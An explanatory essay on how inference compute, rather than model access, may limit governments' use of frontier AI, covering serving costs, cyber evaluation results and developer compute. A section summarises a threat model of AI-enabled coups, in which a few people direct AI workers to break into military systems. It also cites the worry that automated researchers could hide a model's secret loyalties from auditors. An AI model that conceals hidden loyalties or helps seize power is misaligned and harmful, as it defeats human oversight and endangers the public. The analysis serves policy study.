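# Inference Compute as a Limit on Government Use of Frontier AI

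## What inference compute is and why governments want frontier models

Inference means running a trained artificial intelligence model to produce output. It happens every time someone asks the model a question or gives it a task, after training has set the model's internal numbers. Inference compute is the chips, electricity and running time used for inference. Developers measure and price it in tokens, which are units of text about as long as a short word or part of a longer one.

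Governments care about inference because they want to use frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. Officials want them for defending computer networks, military and scientific research, and ordinary administrative work. A handful of companies, most of them American, build these models and control access to the machines that run them. A government may have full permission to use a frontier model and still get little work out of it, because the machines are busy with other customers or the developer's own research. People disagree about how often that happens, and about whether law, security approval, money or staff would limit a government's use first.

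### How a developer serves a model

A trained model consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers set during training. To run the model, an operator copies the weights into the memory of specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs). Some of the most detailed public figures are for DeepSeek-V3 and the related DeepSeek-R1, Chinese models with 671 billion weights each, which anyone can download. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, put the size of each model at about 400 gigabytes even in a compressed 4-bit form. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so a single copy of the model must be spread across several chips.

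The chips first process the whole prompt in parallel. Then they generate the answer one token at a time, and for every token they must read the weights out of memory again. This reading, more than the arithmetic, usually sets the pace. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, with one chip and short prompts:

$$\text{time per token} = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

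Here $N$ is the number of weights, $p$ is the number of bytes each weight occupies, $B$ is the number of bytes the chip can read per second, $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second, and $b$ is the number of requests it handles together (the batch size). The first term is the time spent reading the weights, and the second is the time spent on arithmetic.

Only the second term contains $b$. A chip that reads 3.3 terabytes per second takes about 21 milliseconds to read a model's 70 billion one-byte weights, so one user gets about 47 tokens per second. A hundred users in the same batch also get about 47 each, because one pass through memory serves all of them. Batching stops helping when arithmetic takes as long as reading, at $b^* = pC/2B$. For an H100 with 4-bit weights, that is about 148 users on Yuan and Long's figures. Past that point, a bigger batch slows every user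 down without lowering the cost per token, and the operator does better to start another copy of the model on more chips.

Long tasks also take up memory with the key-value cache, a record the chips keep of each open conversation, which grows with every token read or written. In Erdil's example, a request with 100,000 tokens of context on Mistral Large 2 needs 36 gigabytes of cache, while the whole model takes 244. The chips must read about as much data for seven such requests as for the model itself. AI agents, models that work through multi-step tasks with tools and limited human direction, build up long contexts like this, which makes them expensive to run.

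Scale matters even more for models such as DeepSeek's, which divide most of their weights into "experts" and send each token through only a few of them. In DeepSeek-V3, each token uses 37 billion of the 671 billion weights. A small batch gives each expert so few tokens that most of the chips' computing capacity goes unused, so the operator needs thousands of simultaneous users to keep the chips busy. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3's operators used 320 GPUs for the generating phase: 256 held one expert each, and the rest held spare copies of the busiest experts.

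Yuan and Long estimate the effect on cost. A single eight-chip server running DeepSeek-R1 at a usable speed serves about sixteen people at roughly \$21 per million tokens, and a 96-chip cluster lowers that to \$0.26. The comparison deserves some suspicion because Yuan works for a company, the paper argues for buying a different kind of chip, and the calculation treats all 96 chips as generating output when the design sets some aside for prompts. But these problems are too small to explain the gap. Even if the single server handles a hundred users at a slower speed, the price is still \$9.41, and in Erdil's separate model the efficient arrangement for DeepSeek-V3 uses 54 chips. An agency that buys one server and runs an open model on it will pay far more per token than a large operator does.

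A set of chips can produce only so many tokens per second, however well the operator arranges them. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second for each eight-chip server. When customers ask for more than the chips can produce, the operator can make them wait, slow the service for everyone, or impose rate limits, which cap the tokens or requests each customer may use in a given period.

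A frontier model uses chip time for every token, whereas a ministry that has licensed a word processor can add another user at almost no cost and without taking capacity from the others. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) explains that the chip time each token uses varies with the generation of chip, the other requests in the batch and the length of the context. Chip time that goes to one user is unavailable to others, including the developer's own researchers. In an account of its operations reprinted in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, DeepSeek says it moved chips from serving to research and training at night, when fewer customers were active.

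### Access, capacity and the binding constraint

Model access is permission to use a given model and a technical way to reach it, regardless of the amount of use. Capacity is the amount of inference a user can count on. Contracts can express capacity in chips or in tokens per second, but tokens are the safer unit because chips differ in how much inference they can run. At 50 tokens per second for each user, one H100 sustains 74.2 tokens per second on DeepSeek-R1, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*. The newer B300 sustains 1,779, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*. Both counts appear to include prompt tokens. A promise of a thousand chips could therefore provide 24 times as much capacity if the chips are B300s rather than H100s.

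A binding constraint is the limit that would increase output now if it were loosened, when loosening the others would not. Suppose an agency wants AI agents to look for flaws in the software of water utilities. It has a licence for the model, money to pay for 1,500 agents and enough security-cleared staff to supervise 1,000. Each agent uses 50 tokens per second, but the supplier will provide only 10,000 tokens per second, enough for 200 agents, so the binding constraint is inference compute.

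| Situation | Budget allows | Staff allow | Tokens allow | Agents running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,500 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Budget doubles | 3,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Tokens rise tenfold | 1,500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens rise tenfold, staff double | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Licence suspended | 1,500 | 1,000 | 200 | 0 |

At the start, tokens are the limit, so extra money achieves nothing. With ten times the tokens, staff become the limit, and once the agency has hired more people, the budget does. The other columns matter only if the agency has the licence, in which case they fully determine the result.

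Money and tokens are separate limits only while the supplier has no more tokens to sell. If the agency could get more by paying the going price, it lacks money, even if its staff experience the problem as a rate limit. Anyone who says that capacity is the binding constraint on a government therefore has to show that the government could not have bought more.

### How many agents a system can run

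The number of agents that a system can run at once follows from a division:

$$\text{agents at once} = \frac{\text{total tokens per second}}{\text{tokens per second per agent}}$$

If a developer's machines produce 10 million tokens per second and each agent uses 50 tokens per second, the developer can run 200,000 agents. A government allotted 1% of that output gets 100,000 tokens per second and can run 2,000 agents.

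These figures are assumed but plausible. DeepSeek's published statistics, which appear in Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), show that the company generated 168 billion output tokens in 24 hours, at an average of 20 to 22 tokens per second for each request. That is 1.94 million tokens per second across roughly 90,000 simultaneous streams. DeepSeek used an average of about 1,800 chips, each producing about 1,070 output tokens per second. At that rate, the assumed 10 million tokens per second would take about 9,300 chips. It would take about 4,500 at the 2,200 tokens per second that vLLM, an open-source project for serving models, reports for each newer H200 chip. A frontier model larger than DeepSeek's would need more.

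The formula leaves several things out. An agent that spends half its time waiting for a program to finish generates nothing while it waits, so the same machines could support about twice as many such agents. Processing input reduces the number they can support. DeepSeek's customers sent in 608 billion tokens that day, more than three times what they got back, and although stored results from earlier processing covered over half of that input, the chips had to process the rest.

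The formula's numerator, total output, also depends on its denominator, the speed for each user. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe one configuration in which raising that speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut a chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. Each chip went from serving about 236 streams to less than one, whereas with a fixed total the number would have fallen only about tenfold. If a government needed fast agents, say during a cyberattack, its allotment would shrink far more than the formula implies, unless the contract fixed the speed as well as the total.

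### Why a government's share matters

For some work, only the number of agents the government can run matters. If 2,000 agents can process a tax authority's correspondence, the developer's other 198,000 make no difference to taxpayers. The ratio of the government's agents to the other side's matters when the two are checking or competing with each other, such as when a government tries to verify what a company's systems are doing or defend networks against someone with a similar model.

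In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the fullest account of what a very unequal ratio could lead to. They consider AI well beyond the models of the time, which surpasses top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They argue that the danger comes from exclusive access, because if everyone had such abilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, as others could use the same tools to stop it.

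They expect access to narrow both among companies and within them. Rising training costs reduce the number of companies that can compete, and once AI can do AI research, the first company to reach that point may pull far ahead. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that software improvements alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the four months after that research is fully automated. A short delay before release would then leave outsiders far behind, and delays were already normal. OpenAI demonstrated its model o3 in December 2024 and had not released it when the report appeared. Within a company, management may withhold dangerous capabilities from the public and most employees while senior executives keep access, and automation removes the researchers who used to need access for their jobs. The few people who still have access could direct millions of AI workers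 to break into military systems, plan a political campaign against the institutions that constrain them, or design weapons without human staff who could blow the whistle.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson said that companies get exclusive access by default, but that it is "a lot less clear" whether a head of state could carry out a coup with exclusive access alone. He thought the most obvious use of that access would be to get advice on placing loyal AI systems throughout the government and army. The claim that a head of state could seize power without placing those systems depends on much stronger assumptions about what superhuman AI can do. The argument therefore better supports the claim that exclusive access would give a serious advantage in manoeuvring than the claim that it would be enough for a takeover.

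Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers share capabilities with several independent parties, including auditors, government AI safety institutes and representatives of both the executive and the legislature. How widely developers share a capability would depend on the danger it poses. They would share strategic advice widely, share military capabilities narrowly with oversight from several public bodies, and give cyber capabilities first to those who secure critical systems.

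Anthropic's Glasswing programme resembles that advice on cyber capabilities. It gave selected organisations early use of a model with strong hacking abilities so that they could prepare their defences. *the coup that arrived early*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, presents Glasswing as a case of exclusive access in Forethought's sense. That stretches the term, because a coalition of defenders is close to what Forethought asked for. *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos*, on the same forum, makes the better objection that a private company still decides who may prepare.

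The recommendation sets no minimum number of tokens, chips or agents for the parties who receive access. It says trusted parties should get "the same level of access" as a company's executives, which could refer to amounts or only to models. Yet the paper notes that extra inference compute raised the score of OpenAI's o1 on a mathematics test from around 20% to around 80%, so two users of the same model may not have equal capabilities. An appendix also warns of the case where developers share a model but "the inference compute necessary to achieve the best capabilities is highly concentrated". It proposes rules against misuse for that case, and elsewhere the paper proposes disclosing who uses how much compute and reviewing the largest projects more closely. These measures restrain the party with the most compute without giving the others more.

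How much that omission matters depends on the work. Forethought argues that adding workers helps less in political strategy than in technical research, since a thousand more strategists do not improve a plan as much as a thousand more engineers improve a weapon. Auditing is technical work, and Forethought concedes in a footnote that a company's automated researchers might defeat an audit by doing far more work to hide a model's secret loyalties than the auditors can do to find them. An auditor with 2,000 agents, facing a developer with 198,000, would be at this disadvantage even with identical access to the model.

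## The case that capacity matters more than permission

People who think that computing capacity limits governments more than permission does rely on an argument with four steps:

1. The same model does more work, or better work, when it has more inference.
2. A developer can run far more inference on its best models than a government customer can.
3. Frontier inference is scarce, so every token one user gets is a token another user goes without.
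4. A government that has the developer's model on equal terms is therefore still much the weaker of the two.

The conclusion also assumes that the government is doing something, such as checking or competing with the developer, for which its capacity relative to the developer's matters. The other steps are claims about how models and markets behave, and measurements from 2025 and 2026 support some parts of these claims much better than others.

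### Longer work on one task

A user can spend extra inference by letting a model work longer on one task, having it attempt the same task many times, or giving it more tasks. Most public measurements of longer work on one task come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models could make use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The models solved about another 8% of AISI's tasks when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

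Because returns are logarithmic, the developer's lead in results is smaller than its lead in tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling, so a user with a hundred times as many tokens per task would be about 36 points ahead, which is a large lead but far less than a hundredfold difference in results.

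AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how token budgets affect a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For the best models on hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifts the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI had previously found that horizons doubled every 4.7 months with the budget fixed at 2.5 million tokens, and at that pace a sevenfold gain takes about 13 months. A government limited to a twentieth of the tokens would therefore be roughly as badly off as one limited to a year-old model.

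That comparison is loose. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the test set takes an expert 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation, and the newest models had already beaten the 4.7-month trend. Still, the comparison gives a sense of how much permission a given amount of capacity is worth.

The same trade-off appears in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The first model to complete it was Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind the Glasswing programme, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that its performance was still improving at that limit. A few weeks later, AISI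 tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. A customer with unlimited tokens but only the older version would have missed that improvement.

Outside hacking, the gains from more inference compute vary widely. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with much larger inference budgets than testers normally use. The table shows the average gain from the increase.

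| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

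The two software tests look flat partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI found that scores on them improved by about 25% when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench really is flat, since a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems and varied widely between models.

AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. Much of what ministries do, such as advising on a case or drafting a policy, can't be checked this way. These tasks are probably more like those in HealthBench, in which case a ministry with a small token budget for each task loses little.

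### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$ each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability $1-p$, and it fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 10 attempts, 63% in 100, and nearly 100% in 1,000. A developer with enough compute for 1,000 attempts would be almost certain to succeed, while a government with enough for only 10 would probably fail using the same model.

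The formula exaggerates this advantage because attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons. Suppose the model has a 10% chance on one task in ten and no chance at all on the others. Its average success rate on a single attempt is still 1%, but more attempts soon stop helping:

| Attempts | 1% chance on every task | 10% chance on a tenth of tasks, none on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
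| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |

Real models do run out of new answers to try. McFadyen and colleagues let their models submit up to 999 answers to each problem and stopped a run when the model kept repeating itself. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, between 92% and 100% of the unsolved runs ended this way, with tokens still available.

The programmer who writes as antirez makes the same point about software flaws. He argues that as attempts accumulate, a model runs out of new lines of reasoning, and the limit becomes its intelligence. His example is a bug in the operating system OpenBSD that arises only when several small errors combine. In his own trials, weak models sometimes flagged the individual errors but never understood how they fit together, and he expects that no number of tokens would change this. He concludes that the advantage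 goes to whoever gets better models sooner, which is an argument that permission matters more than capacity.

Somebody also has to recognise the successful attempt. If a model reports a flaw on each of 1,000 attempts and 1% of the reports are real, the agency receives 10 real flaws and 990 false alarms. At half an hour per report, checking them takes 500 hours, and staff time becomes the limit. Most of that work disappears if a program can test each report. McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of checking by telling models, in some runs, whether each answer was right. With this feedback, repeated answers added 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 9 when the models had to judge their own answers.

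Even when a perfect check can pick out any correct answer, many short attempts are often a poor use of tokens. When the same researchers split a fixed budget among ten shorter runs and counted a problem as solved if any run got it right, the score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. The score on FrontierMath rose by less than three points, and the three newest models did worse on it than with a single long run. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget on all five tests. For difficult work with many steps, a government would do better to fund a few long runs than to match a developer's number of attempts.

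### More targets

Diminishing returns matter much less when each run has a new target. The hundredth water company's software can contain flaws that weren't in the software of the first 99, so a hundred times as many tokens can cover about a hundred times as many companies. The returns stop only when the government runs out of targets or people to fix what the agents find. Even modest use can help. When AISI used several frontier models to look for flaws in its own systems, each one found problems worth fixing.

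Breadth is also where a developer's larger supply should give it the clearest lead, because output rises directly with capacity. But a government has a limited number of networks to defend, and covering them may not take much compute. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a simulated company network with much stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost \$168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

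Running one such test on the networks of 10,000 public bodies would cost a government about \$1.7 million in inference at the median price. To finish in 30 days, it would need to keep about 214 runs going at once, roughly a tenth of the 2,000 agents that 1% of a large developer's output could support. Real networks would cost more to test. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems, and a setup mistake gave the models a head start inside it, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. Nobody was watching the network for intruders, although that matters less for a government testing its own defences. Even if each test cost ten times as much, the total of \$17 million would be a small sum for a national government.

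### The developer's advantage

Developers have so much inference compute largely because training a frontier model takes a vast number of chips, which can run the model once training ends. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that these chips could run "millions" of copies. The developer decides how to divide the chips among customers, its own researchers and the next training run, while a government customer has only the compute it can buy.

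How much this advantage matters depends on where developers spend their inference. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Toby Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference at deployment, which answers users' requests, from inference during training, which produces material for training a better model. Ord wrote it when the benefits of training on ever more text seemed to be shrinking, and he asked what would follow if companies put their additional computing into inference instead.

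If AI companies used the extra inference compute at deployment, the best results would come from models that run for a long time on each request. If a model needed 100 times as much inference to reach some level of ability, the same chips could run only 1% as many copies. Users who paid more would get a more capable system, and Ord points out that OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for the versions that used the most inference. Stealing a model's weights would be less worthwhile, because the thief would still have to pay to run it. A ministry with a licence would also have to pay to run the model. This is the most favourable of Ord's scenarios to the view that capacity matters more than permission.

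Inference during training can instead improve the model itself. A developer can have a model reason at length, train a new model to give the same answers without that reasoning, and then repeat the process with the new model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. It searched through possible moves to improve on those its neural network first suggested, then trained the network to match the results of the search. After 40 days, the network played at a professional level without the search, with a rating of 3,055. With the search, its rating was 5,185, far above any human player.

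By these two ratings, a user with permission to run the finished program but almost no computing would have a professional-level player, without paying for any of the millions of games used to train it. A user who also had enough computing for the search would have a much stronger one. To the extent that developers put their gains into the model itself, permission to use the newest model becomes more valuable and capacity less valuable.

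The developer's chips still matter in that case because they let it build the next model sooner. Ord warns that a company could make its best model much more intelligent without outsiders knowing, since the rules he examined mostly apply when a company releases a model. A government that doesn't know a model exists cannot ask for permission to use it. Ord was unsure whether repeated rounds of this training would work for language models, and as of October 2025 he had seen no company do it successfully.

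The Zero Energy results suggest that the models themselves have kept improving, whatever the method. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, also broke in on every run it finished, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost \$429. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, although Thesis9 notes that more time or tokens might have helped it. Even with twice the money, a government using GPT-6 Astra would have got less done than one using GPT-6.2 Astra.

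A user with an inferior model can make up some of the difference with more inference, but it takes a lot. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that matching a model trained with ten times as much computing takes about 25 times as much inference. In every period it examined, performance also levelled off after a certain number of tokens. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, compares models on a multi-step test called The Last Ones. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished once in ten attempts, while the best closed models finished six or seven times. A government could run Kimi K3 on its own chips without asking anyone, but even with plenty of capacity, it would have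 a model that usually fails to finish the test.

The claim that equal permission leaves unequal power therefore depends heavily on what "equal" means. If a government gets the developer's newest model at the same time as the developer, capacity explains most of the remaining difference in power. If it gets an older model, or the public version of one that the company uses internally without restrictions, permission may explain more of the difference than capacity does.

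### Scarcity

Anton Leicht's May 2026 essay *Cut Off* gives the most direct argument that frontier inference is scarce. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, describes access to frontier models as zero-sum, because each new customer uses computing capacity and developers have repeatedly run short and cut back what they offer. At the time, Anthropic was so short of chips that it was looking for spare capacity in other companies' data centres, including one belonging to its rival xAI.

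Leicht argues that falling inference prices do not remove the constraint, because they apply to a given level of ability. What Mythos could do in 2026 may be very cheap a year later, but that does not make its successor cheap. He says the best available capability has been getting more expensive for years. Anyone competing with a rival or defending against an attacker needs the best model available, so lower prices for last year's capabilities are little help.

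Leicht gives no figures for the rising cost, and the two Astra models are a partial counterexample, since the newer and better one did the same job for less than half the price. The claim is more convincing if the cost of frontier use includes the harder jobs that each new model makes possible. AISI finds that an agent uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. As models become able to do week-long projects, their users will want far more tokens, even if each one costs less.

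That distinction limits the argument to certain kinds of government work. A tax authority whose letters do not get harder from year to year can wait for prices to fall and benefit fully when they do, but a cyber defence agency needs the newest model immediately if attackers already have it.

"Zero-sum" also describes only the short run. The number of chips is fixed for a few weeks, but companies can build more data centres over a few years. Leicht recommends this, and also proposes that allies host data centres in exchange for access. Where developers sell to the highest bidder, a government that runs short of tokens could buy more if it had the money. Leicht expects governments to be outbid because they are not used to paying millions of dollars for an AI subscription. If he is right, some governments that seem to lack capacity have budgeted too little for it.

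A bigger budget does not help when a developer refuses to sell compute. The developer might refuse because it values its own research above the revenue, because it has already committed its chips to other customers, or because the government needs a large amount at an hour's notice. An agency responding to a cyberattack could face this problem even if it had paid its ordinary bills for years without trouble.

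### Enough inference or as much as the developer

The main objection to this argument is that a government rarely needs as much inference as a developer, only enough for its task. Whether the objection holds depends on the task, and the answer differs considerably for three that governments might take on: auditing a developer's claims, finding flaws in public networks, and keeping up with a developer's research.

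An audit can take little compute when the developer claims that a model can do something. AISI's ten attempts at The Last Ones with Mythos Preview used at most a billion tokens in total. A government with 1% of the assumed developer's output, or 100,000 tokens per second, would get through a billion in less than three hours. The developer could do it in two minutes, but the result would be the same.

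Auditors have a harder job when the developer claims that a model cannot do something dangerous. If performance is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, and McFadyen and colleagues note that tests with large budgets reveal what well-resourced users could achieve. A test that stops at 10 million tokens does not show what the model can do when somebody else runs it with a billion, an amount that AISI says one model has already used to rebuild an existing program. The auditor therefore has to match the largest budget that anyone is likely to use on a single task, but not the developer's total.

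Auditors also have little time. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and according to Thesis9, OpenAI published its own safety report on the model on 17 November. At 100,000 tokens per second, an auditor could use about 35 billion tokens in four days, enough for about 35 tasks at a billion each. An auditor who wanted to try a thousand would need nearly four months. With so short a deadline, extra capacity would be valuable to that auditor whatever the developer was doing with its own chips. The exception is an audit in which the developer's systems actively hide something, because the amount of work on each side then matters directly.

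For flaws in public networks, the defender's compute should be compared with the attacker's. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, argues that defenders must use more tokens finding flaws than attackers use exploiting them, and estimates that one 100-million-token attempt with Mythos costs \$12,500. The estimate looks high because it amounts to \$125 per million tokens, about a hundred times the most that AISI paid in its earlier tests, although Mythos is a more expensive model. Breunig's principle deserves more attention than the price, because antirez wrote his argument about intelligence in response to that principle.

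A small extension of the repeated-attempts formula shows when each of them is right. Suppose the defender makes $d$ attempts to find a particular flaw and fixes it if one succeeds, after which an attacker with the same model makes $a$ attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the attacker finds a flaw the defender missed is:

$$P(\text{attacker gets in}) = (1-p)^d\left[1-(1-p)^a\right]$$

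If $p$ is 1% and the defender makes 500 attempts, the attacker's chance of getting in stays below 1% however many attempts the attacker makes, because the defender has almost certainly fixed the flaw already. If $p$ is 0.01%, the same 500 attempts usually miss the flaw. An attacker who also makes 500 attempts then gets in about 5% of the time, and one who makes 50,000 gets in about 94% of the time. Breunig's spending race therefore applies to flaws that the model finds rarely. A fixed amount of inference is enough for flaws it finds easily, and only a better model helps with flaws it cannot find at all.

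A government may therefore need only a moderate amount of inference, used early, to defend ordinary public services against criminals. To defend military systems against another state, it has to worry about rare flaws and how much inference that state can buy. In either case, it doesn't need to match the computing of OpenAI or Anthropic unless the attacker is using one of those companies' computing on a similar scale.

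How much inference compute a government has relative to a developer matters most when the government is trying to keep up with the developer's research. If it wants a public laboratory to advance as fast as a private one, the amount it needs will rise as the private laboratory's does. The gap could also widen with each round of research, since a developer that uses inference to train its next model will do the following round with a better model. A developer with a hundred times as many agents would not do research a hundred times faster, because the agents would duplicate each other's work and wait for the same experiments, but it would still be ahead.

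Few governments have a reason to run that race. More of them may want to check a developer's research as it happens, which requires inference capacity in proportion to the developer's. Suppose checking a piece of work takes a tenth of the inference used to produce it. If a developer had 198,000 agents doing research, a government would need 19,800 to check everything, so a government with 2,000 could check about a tenth of the work. If the developer then expanded tenfold and the government did not, the government could check only about 1%.

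## How much inference AI companies use for their own research

The figure of 198,000 research agents in that example is an assumption. The best public evidence on the real number is OpenAI's September 2026 description of how its researchers had been using agents that summer. The number was probably far smaller than 198,000, although use was growing very fast.

### OpenAI's figures for August 2026

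OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than \$600 of inference a day at API prices, the prices per token that OpenAI charges outside customers. The researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than \$7,000 a day. Across the research organisation at that time, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked.

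To get the dollar figures, OpenAI ranked its researchers by their use of coding agents and priced the inference used by the people at those two points. It counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The third figure is the total time that agents spent running, converted into eight-hour days. OpenAI says its data cover most, but not all, agent use.

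At eight hours per workday, 3.1 workdays is 24.8 hours, so OpenAI would get almost the same figure if each researcher kept a single agent running day and night, a possibility that the investor Tunguz raises. Actual use was much less even. In June, OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reported that the heaviest 1% of users in the company regularly had agents working for more than 60 hours a day in total, by running several at once.

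Running time is also a poor guide to how much research gets done. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the 3.1 workdays as "research output", but an agent that spends all night on a dead end adds as many hours as one that spends it finding an important bug. The agents also needed help. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output. A government with the same agents, but without researchers who could redirect them, would get less work out of them.

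The newsletter The Rundown AI adds that one cannot work out what the inference cost OpenAI from API prices, because OpenAI does not pay itself a profit margin. But API prices are more useful for a comparison with governments, because they are roughly what a government would pay for the same tokens.

### The total for all researchers

The two percentiles do not determine the average, but they do set a minimum. At worst, the bottom half of researchers used nothing, the next 40% used exactly \$600 each, and the top 10% used exactly \$7,000 each:

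$$\text{average} \geq 0.5 \times \$0 + 0.4 \times \$600 + 0.1 \times \$7{,}000 = \$940 \text{ per researcher per day}$$

OpenAI does not say how many people work in its research organisation. At the August rate, 1,000 people would have used at least \$0.34 billion of inference a year.

The true total is probably higher, because some of the top 10% must have used much more than \$7,000. A common way to estimate the missing values is to assume a lognormal distribution, in which a few people use far more than the rest. The lognormal distribution that fits both percentiles has an average of about \$3,770 per person a day, or \$1.4 billion a year for 1,000 people.

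Both the minimum and the lognormal estimate are small parts of OpenAI's compute budget. The company's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend \$50 billion on compute in 2026, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. The minimum is 0.7% of that budget and the lognormal estimate is 2.8%. Both shares are probably too high, because the estimates use API prices while the budget reflects what OpenAI pays for its compute. The shares also depend on the assumed headcount, but OpenAI would need about 14,600 researchers for the minimum to reach 10% of the budget, or 3,600 for the lognormal estimate to reach it.

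For 1,000 researchers, that running time is equivalent to about 1,030 agents running at any moment on a working day. The government in the earlier example, with 1% of a large developer's output, could run 2,000. The comparison is rough because agents use different amounts of inference. OpenAI's research agents cost at least \$38 an hour at API prices, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on the Zero Energy network cost about \$11 an hour.

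A large government could nevertheless have paid for as much agent inference as OpenAI's researchers were using in August 2026, if OpenAI had been willing to sell it. Anyone who argues that governments lack the capacity to keep up with a developer's research therefore needs another reason. The two main possibilities are the other computing that research requires and how fast agent use is growing.

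### Where the rest of the compute goes

A developer uses compute in four main ways:

- **Final training runs** produce the models that it releases.
- **Experiments** test ideas before those runs. This category also includes producing artificial training data and training models that the company never releases.
- **Agents' own inference** produces the tokens with which agents write code, read results and monitor other work.
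- **Service to customers** produces the tokens that outsiders use.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test a new training method. The agent uses \$50 of tokens to write the code and watch the results, but the test occupies 500 chips for a day. At \$1.50 per chip-hour, the test costs \$18,000. OpenAI's figures for agent use would include the \$50 of tokens but not the \$18,000 for the test.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute for all four uses at the five American developers that have the most. The estimate is in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by how much arithmetic it can do compared with an Nvidia H100.

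| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

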